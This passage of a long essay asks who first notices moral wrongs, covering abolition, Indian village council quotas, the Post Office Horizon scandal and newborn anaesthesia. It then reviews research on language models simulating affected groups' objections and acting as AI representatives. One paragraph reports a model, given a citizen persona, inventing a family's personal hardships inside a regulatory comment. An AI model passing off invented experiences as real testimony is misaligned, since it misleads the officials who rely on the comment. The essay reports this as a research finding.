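*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* takes a middle view, recommending that inquirers use social position only as a guide to where to look first and drop it when they have better information. If two people belong to the same racial minority but only one has suffered discrimination, the inquirer should turn first to the one who has. The essay does not recommend complete deference, although it leaves open whether there are moral reasons to defer more.

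This rule answers much of Táíwò's objection, because Helen would have had to ask someone who had lived in the neighbourhood she wanted to write about. Following it takes more effort than asking whoever is nearby, and an inquirer who doesn't make that effort will end up asking someone like the professor instead.

Inquirers who seek evidence can also uncover wrongs that nobody has complained about, if they ask about more than whether people are satisfied. If a labour inspector had asked Jayamma whether the brick kiln treated her unfairly, she might well have said no. She could still have told him what work the women and the men each did, and which group earned more.

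## Who noticed first in actual cases of moral error?

One way to test the claim that affected people are the best reporters of a wrong is to ask, in historical cases, who noticed the wrong, whom the people in power believed, and what eventually changed their minds. This test is limited because historians mostly write about objections that turned out to be right. Their cases can show how long a society ignored a sound objection, but not how many mistaken ones it received in the meantime.

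### Slavery and the Golden Rule

Enslaved people were almost certainly the first to notice that slavery was wrong, because they knew what it did to them long before any philosopher argued against it. It is much less clear what persuaded everyone else.

Anderson (2015) argues in *Moral bias and corrective practices* that the usual methods of moral philosophy had little effect on American defenders of slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Slaveholders could accept the rule and deny that they were breaking it. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson describes the many volumes in which slaveholders claimed that slaves were content and better off than wage workers in the North, whom an employer could dismiss in a recession. A slaveholder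 who believed this might sincerely think that he treated his slaves as he would want a master to treat him.

Anderson thinks slaves' actions were better evidence than anything in these debates. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to become slaves. Slaves who did not escape broke tools, left plantations without a pass, or killed and ate their owners' pigs. On Anderson's account, slaves declared through each of these acts that they did not accept the system.

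People who opposed slavery could be biased too. Nicolas de Condorcet, the French philosopher behind the jury theorem, wanted equal rights for women immediately but thought that most slaves should wait decades for their freedom. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, which sets out Anderson's argument before criticising it, Condorcet imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, despite having raped and murdered slaves, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson attributes this to Condorcet's privilege and isolation from the slaves in the colonies.

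White abolitionists tended to see slavery as a matter of cruelty and deprivation, which called for sympathy and protection. Their Black allies corrected them by demanding full political and legal rights. Slaves who freed themselves or served as soldiers also gave white people evidence against the belief that slaves were unfit for freedom.

Anderson concludes that correcting the biases of powerful people takes disruptive protest as well as argument, and that the oppressed must take part themselves. The American case supports her doubts about argument better than it supports the idea that resistance changed slaveholders' minds. Slaveholders had seen people escape for generations and had found ways to explain it. In 1851 the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright attributed escapes to a mental illness he named drapetomania. The South gave up slavery only after losing a war. Resistance probably did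 more to inform Northerners, who had less to lose by believing what they learned from it.

### How British abolitionism began

The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, when activists founded a society to abolish it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, but they also included Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, former slaves who wrote against slavery and belonged to the Sons of Africa. Animal Charity Evaluators, in an archived report that it no longer considers representative of its best research, adds that the threat of slave revolts played no major part in the 1807 ban. Opponents of abolition mentioned that threat far more often than supporters did.

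These campaigners did not discover that slavery was wrong. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that recognizing this never took much insight, and that anti-slavery feeling was already widespread in Britain by the 1780s. People who learned about the trade were often horrified but did nothing. He compares them to meat-eaters today, who in his view know that eating meat is cruel but do it anyway because "it's just what we do".

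Brown therefore asks why some people began to act. He thinks the American Revolution created the conditions. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters, which turned a subject both had preferred not to discuss into a political issue. The Quakers, a Christian group with no fixed doctrine and an unusual tolerance for dissenters, did much of the organising. They had first turned against slaveholding among themselves, partly to reinforce their own identity. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was 23 or 24 when it began and saw it as a way to make his name.

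Slaves had also objected in much earlier societies. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Brown, summarises his view that slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but no lasting moral campaign against it existed before the British one. If so, rulers could have known about slaves' objections for thousands of years, but those objections were not enough to end slavery.

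Tam uses the British case against Anderson. She argues that Anderson's model requires the oppressed to confront the powerful directly and as equals, which enslaved people in the colonies could not do in Britain. She also doubts that the British public had a moral error to correct. Defenders of the trade in Parliament mostly avoided the question of justice and talked about the economy. Tam thinks that ordinary Britons went along with the trade because of what they expected of one another as a nation, and that abolitionists won them over by making it a matter of national honour.

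This is a good objection to the claim that enslaved people led the British campaign, but they still supplied much of its information. Tam accepts that many of the abolitionists' arguments relied on interviews or other meetings with former slaves, and that resistance on ships and in the colonies won over some former seamen and slaveholders, who later became activists. She suggests that slave resistance and the British movement worked in tandem.

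### Who joined, and what they failed to ask

Economic records give a better idea of which Britons acted. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) uses about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Parishes that industrialised more sent more petitions. In a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group among signatories whose occupations are known, and they tended to sign earlier than others. Among prominent men of the period, manufacturers were also especially likely to join the anti-slavery society, and only being a Quaker predicted membership more strongly.

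Manufacturers had little to lose from abolition. In the Parliament that debated it in 1833, 30 per cent of members with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, as did 15 per cent of those from the gentry and 7 per cent of those with noble titles. Only one manufacturer had such links. But financial interest doesn't fully explain support for abolition, because titled members had weaker links to slavery than merchants and still seem to have supported abolition less. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness than other members, including in debates unrelated to slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both interests and values mattered. Their evidence is about who was willing to act on a known wrong, and it suggests the most willing were outsiders who did not profit from it.

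These outsiders knew much less about what should replace slavery. Brown says none of the abolitionists took much interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. Nearly all expected freed people to go on working much as before, and most believed in racial inferiority. The plan Parliament debated in 1833 compensated the slave owners and turned the slaves into apprentices.

Many freed people grew food for their own families instead of sugar, worked shorter hours, and took time to recover from injuries. Tam reports Anderson's finding that white observers saw this as laziness, even though they admired a man who was his own boss. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work were critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom. Outsiders had recognised the wrong and organised against it, but the people who had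 suffered it had a better idea of the remedy, which reverses the roles in Dewey's remark about the shoe.

One could object that Anderson's broader conclusion generalises from one case. She draws on several countries and on the American civil rights movement, but her main evidence is the end of slavery in societies colonised by Europeans. A general rule about moral progress would need a wider range of cases, including some where protest failed and some where argument was enough. The British campaign already fits her account poorly, because the people who did most of the persuading were not the victims.

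### Women as village leaders in India

A policy in India comes closer to an experiment. In the 1990s a constitutional amendment gave village councils more control over local spending and required states to reserve a third of council leader positions for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after public works such as wells and roads. Officials in West Bengal listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third one for a woman leader, so the choice did not depend on what local voters wanted.

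Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, compared reserved and unreserved councils in two districts. In Birbhum, West Bengal, they studied 161 councils, 54 of them reserved, and surveyed two randomly chosen villages in each. In Udaipur, a poorer and much drier district of Rajasthan, they surveyed 100 hamlets, 40 of them under reserved councils. Men led almost all the unreserved councils.

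The researchers measured what men and women wanted by recording the requests and complaints villagers had brought to the council in the previous six months. Villagers had to go to the council office to complain, so a complaint was a sign that they cared about the subject. The researchers then counted what the councils had built or repaired over about two years.

| District and type of work | Share of women's public works requests | Share of men's public works requests | Result in reserved councils | Result in other councils |
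|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbhum, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| Birbhum, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Udaipur, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
| Udaipur, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% of hamlets had good roads | 98% |

All four differences between reserved and other councils are statistically significant. The results for roads are especially persuasive because they go in opposite directions in the two districts. In Birbhum, women did most of the paid labour on the roads and asked for road works more often than men. In Udaipur, men travelled a long way to look for work and had more use for good roads. In each district, women leaders did more of what women had asked for.

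The women who held reserved posts were poorer, less educated and less experienced than male leaders, which might have affected their spending. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore also compared them with men who were new to the job, men who could not stand for it again, and men in posts reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and the results hardly changed.

The researchers conclude that these women leaders served other women better because they wanted the same things. Women in both districts fetched the drinking water, so a woman leader did not need to hear a complaint to know that a distant well was a burden. When women in a particular village had complained about something, a woman leader was no more likely than a man to spend money on it, which suggests that women leaders were not simply paying more attention to women's complaints. This test was weak in Birbhum, where the researchers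 had men's complaints from only 48 villages.

Having a woman in charge may also have made complaining easier. In Birbhum, women had brought a complaint in 20 per cent of villages under reserved councils and 11 per cent of other villages. In Udaipur, the two figures were almost equal, at 64 and 62 per cent.

Later studies disagree about whether these reservations change spending. *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders* (Green, Singh and Sood), a preliminary paper, is the largest and covers 4,351 councils in Rajasthan. Councils that were not reserved in either 2005 or 2010 averaged about 52 public works projects between 2011 and 2014. A reservation in 2005 lowered this by an estimated 0.03 projects and one in 2010 by 0.86, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The paper also found no meaningful effect on water, roads or sanitation. It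 found no meaningful difference between councils reserved for four terms in a row and councils never reserved, but those two groups included only 143 councils in total.

Other research is just as divided. Green and colleagues describe a study of 106 councils in southern India, in which women gave drinking water a higher priority than men did, but reservations had no effect on infrastructure. They also describe a survey of 242 villages in 16 states, in which reservations reduced the time people spent fetching water.

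Green and colleagues suggest that men may have learned to put female relatives forward and govern through them. Alternatively, male leaders may have adopted some of women's priorities because a woman might hold the post next. The first explanation does not seem to hold everywhere, since *Tokenism or Agency* (Ban and Rao) found no evidence that women leaders in southern India were mere tokens. But reservations do little to help women win these posts after they end. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026), a study of more than 25,000 local bodies, found that an earlier reservation raised women's chance of winning an open seat by only 1 to 4 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and did not raise it at all in Rajasthan.

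The original results seem sound for the places and years they cover, but they don't justify expecting the same effect everywhere. They also don't show that the earlier spending was a moral error. In Birbhum, 67 per cent of reserved councils had set up an informal school, compared with 82 per cent of unreserved ones, and the children who missed out might have preferred the old priorities.

### The Post Office and its software

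The British Post Office had a much clearer warning from the people it was harming. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches under contract, and the Post Office expected them to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon soon showed shortfalls that many subpostmasters could not explain. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in Wales, reported problems in 2000. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

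Some subpostmasters used up their savings to cover shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. Its helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having the same trouble.

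Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters rarely could, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Each subpostmaster was also easy to dismiss, since some branch staff do steal and a thief might well blame the computer. Theft became a much less plausible explanation once hundreds of people who had never met reported similar problems, but the Post Office kept treating their cases as separate.

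In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Bates and others formed a campaign group. Eventually 555 people sued the Post Office. In December 2019, about 19 years after Bates first complained, a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more in 2024.

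In July 2025, Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. But the Post Office maintained throughout that the data were accurate. Williams wrote that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

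The subpostmasters had evidence that no manager or judge could have, because each knew whether she had taken the money. They couldn't say which fault in the software was responsible, and they needed engineers and lawyers to prove that a fault existed. Many of the subpostmasters were respected shopkeepers whose neighbours trusted them with their pensions, yet courts accepted the software's figures over their word.

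### Victims who cannot object

Some victims, such as animals and infants, can't complain, vote or go to court. Laws against cruelty to animals and neglect of infants exist because other people noticed the harm and cared about it. People can therefore recognise a wrong and act against it without hearing from its victims. But those who speak for such victims have to find some other way to learn what is happening to them, and they can be mistaken for a long time.

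Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. They thought newborns felt little pain and feared the drugs would be dangerous. They often gave a paralysing drug, so the baby couldn't struggle. In 1985 a premature baby called Jeffrey Lawson had heart surgery this way in Washington, D.C., and died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, found out afterwards that he had received no anaesthetic and began to campaign.

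In 1987 the doctor Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a small randomised trial of a strong painkiller in premature babies having heart surgery. Babies who received it had a much weaker hormonal response to the operation and fewer complications than babies who did not. The American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed anaesthesia for newborns that year. Babies' bodies had been producing this evidence all along, but nobody could use it until researchers thought to measure it.

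Animals can give evidence through their choices as well as their bodies. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals, chaired by the zoologist Roger Brambell, recommended against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages because it thought the wire would be uncomfortable. When Hughes and Black let hens choose between floors in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had favoured. The committee had good intentions but guessed wrong, like the people in Eyal and colleagues' experiments who imagined being their partner.

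A hen's choice between two floors does not show whether either is good enough, or whether people should keep hens in cages at all. Those questions require a moral argument, which hens cannot join. It is encouraging that the British campaign against the slave trade succeeded even though most of its members were not victims. But the abolitionists could have asked enslaved people what they wanted, and mostly did not. Animal advocates cannot ask animals, so they have even more reason to test their assumptions against what animals do.

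Future people cannot provide even this kind of evidence, because they do not exist yet. Wales has had a commissioner to represent future generations since 2016, but if the commissioner misjudges what they will need, none of them can say so until they are living with the result. The closest evidence is what people today resent about decisions earlier generations made for them, such as where to bury toxic waste. This helps somewhat with harms likely to stay the same, such as poisoned water, but very little with harms nobody has experienced yet.

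## Can an AI system predict what an affected group would object to?

Unlike hens and future people, most affected people can say what they object to. But finding and consulting them takes time and money, so some researchers and companies have begun to ask a language model instead. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. Elsabeth's college could give one the plans for a new building, tell it to answer as a student who uses a wheelchair, and get a list of objections within a minute.

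In what researchers call persona prompting, a language model is instructed to answer as a member of a given group would. This resembles imagining being one's partner, which did not help the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment. But a model has learned from a great deal of writing by wheelchair users about buildings, which Janie has probably never read. It would very likely mention ramps and heavy doors, but it might not mention a floor with no door buttons near the elevator, which Elsabeth discovered by waiting there.

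### Text about a group and text by a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argued that persona prompting is likely to fail partly because online text seldom states its author's race, gender or disability. A page that mentions a blind person may well have a sighted author. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. For example, when asked about immigration in this persona, GPT-4 explained that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

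The other reason is that training rewards a model for producing likely text, so it may keep repeating a group's most typical answer. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. It would be a serious fault in a model used to detect moral errors, because a decision-maker has usually heard the typical complaint already.

The researchers tested four models in the summer of 2023, using 3,200 human participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then used six measures to determine which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

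One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people, so the problem is not confined to marginalized groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. The models showed no such tendency when they judged whether a message was offensive.

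The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible ratings. Models answering as non-binary people often described others ignoring their pronouns, while a real participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made it nonsensical before it was as varied as the human answers. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, but differences remained.

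### Personas in newer models

These problems may persist in newer models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a persona tended to improve the match for majority groups and worsen it for minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

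One example is an online comment attacking laws about what women may do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A large Llama model given a woman's persona assigned an 84 per cent probability to "not offensive at all", leaving 16 per cent for all the other ratings. Four people are too few to establish what women think, but the model understated the disagreement among these four.

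Personas had an uneven effect only in models that had also been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that Wang and colleagues' explanation of flattening is incomplete. A model that predicted text perfectly would give a rare answer as often as people write it. Instruction training is a likelier cause, because it tends to concentrate a model's answers on fewer options. If so, developers could in principle reduce the problem without collecting different text.

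Other studies disagree about how much a persona changes a model's answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and race had the weakest influence. But when the Pew Research Center simulated people from detailed profiles, the simulated answers exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). Errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults, according to the main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026).

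### Predicting real objections to regulations

These studies mostly test answers to questions that a researcher chose. Objecting also involves deciding what to complain about, and the best test of that comes from American rulemaking. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before making the rule final. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used some to build a test called DOCKETBench.

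The test covers 558 rulemakings, each with one or more proposed rules. The researchers used language models to divide the proposals into 22,837 provisions, such as a single duty or deadline, and the comments into 43,371 distinct claims. They counted each set of near-identical form letters once. They then showed the provisions to three OpenAI and two Llama models and asked each model which claims members of the public were likely to submit.

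For each claim a model produced, a program found the three most similar human claims from the same rulemaking. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each pair as the same, related, different or opposing, and only "same" counted as a match. If a commenter had written that 30 days was too short for small manufacturers to comply, a model's claim that they needed more than 30 days would match, but a request to define "small manufacturer" would not.

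Without personas, between 18 and 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a human one. More than half were about a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that no commenter had. The models covered between 27 and 40 per cent of the human claims.

The researchers also ran the four larger models with seven personas, including a labour union, a company and an ordinary citizen, and pooled the results. Coverage rose to between 46 and 60 per cent, mostly because the models wrote more. GPT-5-mini wrote an average of 151 claims per rulemaking, up from 47, while the share that matched a human claim hardly changed, from 19.6 to 19.8 per cent. The scoring also favoured longer lists, because each model claim could match at most three human ones. One Llama model was an exception. With personas, it covered more human claims while writing only about half as many of its own.

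Asking a model to write as a particular group also did little to help it predict that group's claims. When a model wrote as a union, for instance, its claims were barely more likely to match real union claims than those of other groups.

The models also objected in a different way from people. These figures are for GPT-5-mini without a persona:

| Type of claim | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
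| Asks the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues about procedure, such as unclear wording | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argues from values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An agency that relied on these predictions would expect requests for clearer wording and be unprepared for how many people opposed the rule entirely. The village women opposed the firewood ban outright and argued from experience, two things that GPT-5-mini's predictions seldom included.

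A persona can make a model write as if from personal experience. When GPT-5-mini was asked for a full comment on a fuel regulation from an ordinary citizen, it described a soybean-farming family in a small town. The narrator "saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town" when a biodiesel plant cut shifts. The model invented this family, so an official who took the comment as testimony about real events would be misled.

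### Labour unions and government bodies

Spangher and colleagues also measured which commenters the models tended to side with. They took the cases in which a model and a commenter had made a point about the same thing, and calculated how often the two points agreed rather than conflicted. "Government" here means government bodies that submitted comments, such as state agencies. Without personas, the results were:

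| Model | Agreement with government bodies | Agreement with labour unions | Agreement with all commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 46% | 53% |

Every model's claims agreed less with those of unions than with those of government bodies, although GPT-5's difference could be due to chance. Spangher and colleagues estimate that about half of the gap in agreement between unions and other commenters arises because unions write about different things. Three-quarters of unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 14 per cent of other groups' claims and 6 per cent of the models'.

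The wording of the request may also have contributed. It listed industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts as groups to consider, but not unions. However, it also left out government bodies, and the models agreed with those more than with most other groups. The request was for a prediction of what people would say, not for the model's own opinion. A low score therefore means that a model often predicted the opposite of what unions said, which is a forecasting error whether or not the model is biased against unions.

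With personas, the models' agreement with unions ranged from 36 to 56 per cent. Adding personas raised agreement by 18 percentage points for the larger Llama model, but changed it by no more than 5 points for the OpenAI models, lowering it for two of them.

### How far the results can be trusted

People do not always agree with one another either. Spangher and colleagues compared randomly chosen commenters with others in the same rulemaking and found that they agreed 75 per cent of the time, more often than any model did. They agreed with unions 67 per cent of the time, but that figure is based on only six pairs of claims. In a looser comparison, using human claims from other rulemakings at the same agency, people agreed with unions 14 per cent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 per cent of the time.

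The main text of *DOCKET* states that models side with unions even less than human commenters do. Its appendix concludes, more cautiously, that models side with the typical commenter, who seldom sides with unions. The appendix seems right, given how little evidence there is about unions. If so, the models have no special bias against workers, but they may still be bad at detecting wrongs. For example, a forecast of the typical comment will leave out a danger that miners report but most commenters know nothing about.

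The 75 per cent figure also does not measure how many of one person's claims other people make. Many commenters may raise points that nobody else does, and then even a well-informed human forecaster would miss many of their claims. The models' 18 to 30 per cent is low, but it is not fair to judge them against 100 per cent.

Another worry is that an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the judging. A person who checked 52 pairs blind agreed with its labels 86.5 per cent of the time, but its "opposing" labels were unreliable. Four other AI judges confirmed only 18 to 33 per cent of them, and usually classed the two claims as merely related. Two further judges also found that agreement was lowest for unions, but they ranked the models differently. The finding about unions is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages or any comparison between models.

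Commenters also choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of affected people. In the full collection, individuals sent about 7.7 million comments, industry about 164,000 and labour unions about 5,500. A worker without a union who never heard about the proposal does not appear at all. Some of the models' unmatched claims may be objections such people would have made, but DOCKETBench cannot give the models credit for them.

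GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, dates from 2025, and the researchers ran it on a low reasoning setting, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But GPT-5 had the lowest share of matching claims, at 18 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older and weaker model, had the highest. Giving GPT-5 personas raised its share to 20 per cent, and giving it facts taken from real comments on other rules raised it to 25 per cent.

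### Better results in opinion surveys

Recent models do considerably better when someone else has chosen the question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested them on 382 cases in which a group's answer to a survey question differed from the national figure by more than chance would explain. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of the difference right in 79 to 83 per cent of cases, with half credit for repeating the national figure. A specialised model scored 84 per cent. These scores are well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but closer to the 77 per cent scored by a conventional statistical model based on demographic data.

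Knowing the size is more useful than knowing the direction. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) expressed the accuracy of sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, as a number of survey respondents. A model is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 20 people. The best model was worth 23 respondents on older surveys. On polls conducted after every model had finished training, it was worth 49.

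For a particular demographic or political group, the strongest model was worth 27 members of that group. If 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question, the typical error of a random sample of 27 is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 27) = 0.094

That is a typical error of about 9 percentage points. When the researchers also gave the model the real result for the whole population, its estimates were as accurate as a survey of 163 group members, which has a typical error of about 4 points. This is the strongest evidence in favour of simulating groups. A pollster could use the model to estimate the opinions of a minority with few members in the sample, but only after surveying the public.

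Accuracy was also uneven. A tenth of the questions produced half of the best model's squared error. In surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents, probably because the views of people there appear less often online. Khanna and Li (2025) note in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little presence on the websites that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. Accuracy can also vary within a rich country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44.

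Asking several models does not solve the problem, because their errors are related. On the older surveys, the sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so a decision-maker should not be reassured when two models agree that a group has no objection.

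Surveys are also an easier test than DOCKETBench. A pollster who asks whether a deadline is too short has already thought of the objection, so the model only has to estimate how many people share it.

### Simulations built from interviews

A model can also learn about particular people instead of relying on a label. A team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build a simulation of each person. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the simulation got 68 per cent right. Simulations built only from demographic facts scored about 70 per cent on the same scale.

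That substantial improvement suggests that much of the weakness of personas comes from how little information a label such as "Black woman" provides. But researchers have since had trouble repeating it with other kinds of personal data. One example is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), whose figures the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026). The researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including test results and financial decisions, and had it predict their answers to 164 new questions.

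With all this information, the simulations scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. The simulations improved more at capturing differences between people, where the correlation rose from 0.145 with demographic facts to 0.197 with the full data, but both correlations are low. The simulations were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views.

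The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. Park's team used open-ended interviews, in which people could bring up what mattered to them, and tested the simulations mainly on general social attitudes. The later study used answers to fixed questions and tested the simulations on subjects such as false news and job applications. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites another experiment, on marketing questions, in which interviews worked no better than questionnaires, so the interview format may not be the whole explanation. The paper also cites studies in which people's online activity or years of public comments produced better simulations.

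Even the most successful of these methods starts by listening to real people at length. If a college had interviewed Elsabeth for two hours, she would probably have mentioned the elevator.

### Lists that help people think

Simulated objections can give people a useful starting point even if they don't accurately predict real ones. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had language models play many stakeholders and list the risks of companion chatbots. They then asked 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, working in 11 teams, to identify risks themselves. Some teams started from the simulated list, and the others from a list that 45 AI practitioners had written.

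Teams with the simulated list identified more risks, including more risks to society as a whole. The experiment was small, and a longer list of risks is not necessarily more accurate. The experiment also compared simulated stakeholders with practitioners, so it can't show whether a list written by other chatbot users would have worked even better. But the people who made the final list of risks were users of the technology, who could ignore suggestions that didn't fit their experience and add risks the models had missed.

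## Can an AI system speak for people who have told it their views?

Elsabeth's college could ask a language model what a wheelchair user might say about a new building. It could also give Elsabeth an AI agent that interviews her and then speaks for her at meetings she has no time to attend. Such an agent is an AI representative, which learns a particular person's views and argues for them in a discussion.

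An AI representative at least starts from something a real person said, while a simulation speaks for people nobody has asked. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a trial of AI personas that stood in for groups missing from a policy discussion. One human delegate warned that the personas could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) add that people should be able to see and correct what an agent says in their name. People whom a model only simulates cannot do this.

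In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) count an agent as a good representative if the group reaches an outcome its members value just as much, even if the agent doesn't say what the person would have said. This standard is too weak for detecting errors. Suppose the college's building committee would have outvoted Elsabeth anyway. An agent that never mentioned the missing door buttons would lead to the same building, so it would count as a perfect representative under that voting rule, but the committee would not have heard about the buttons. The standard becomes stricter if the agent has to match her under many decision procedures, including some in which her complaint would have changed the outcome.

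### How an AI representative works

Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. When it joins a discussion, it writes a short opinion for her, either from these notes alone or after another interview about the topic.

The agents can read all the opinions and propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Each agent then ranks the proposals. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that chooses the proposal that would beat each of the others head to head, if there is one. The user can edit the notes, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the site recalculates the result. Each week, another model picks the recent action by her agent that seems most likely to have misrepresented her, and an email shows it to her.

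Such agents are appealing because a person could be interviewed once and represented in many discussions. In the same week, Elsabeth's agent could bring up the issue of the door buttons with the building committee and in a city consultation on public buildings.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI representatives with 746 people. They recruited participants online to match the United States population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant went through three procedures in random order, each on a different AI policy topic, such as privacy or deepfakes. Every procedure ended with a budget divided among four priorities.

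| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Answered an agent's questions, after which the agent joined the debate for her | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered questions from one AI, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

In the first two procedures, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafted a budget after each of three rounds. The representative's interview had only three questions, the first about how to divide the money.

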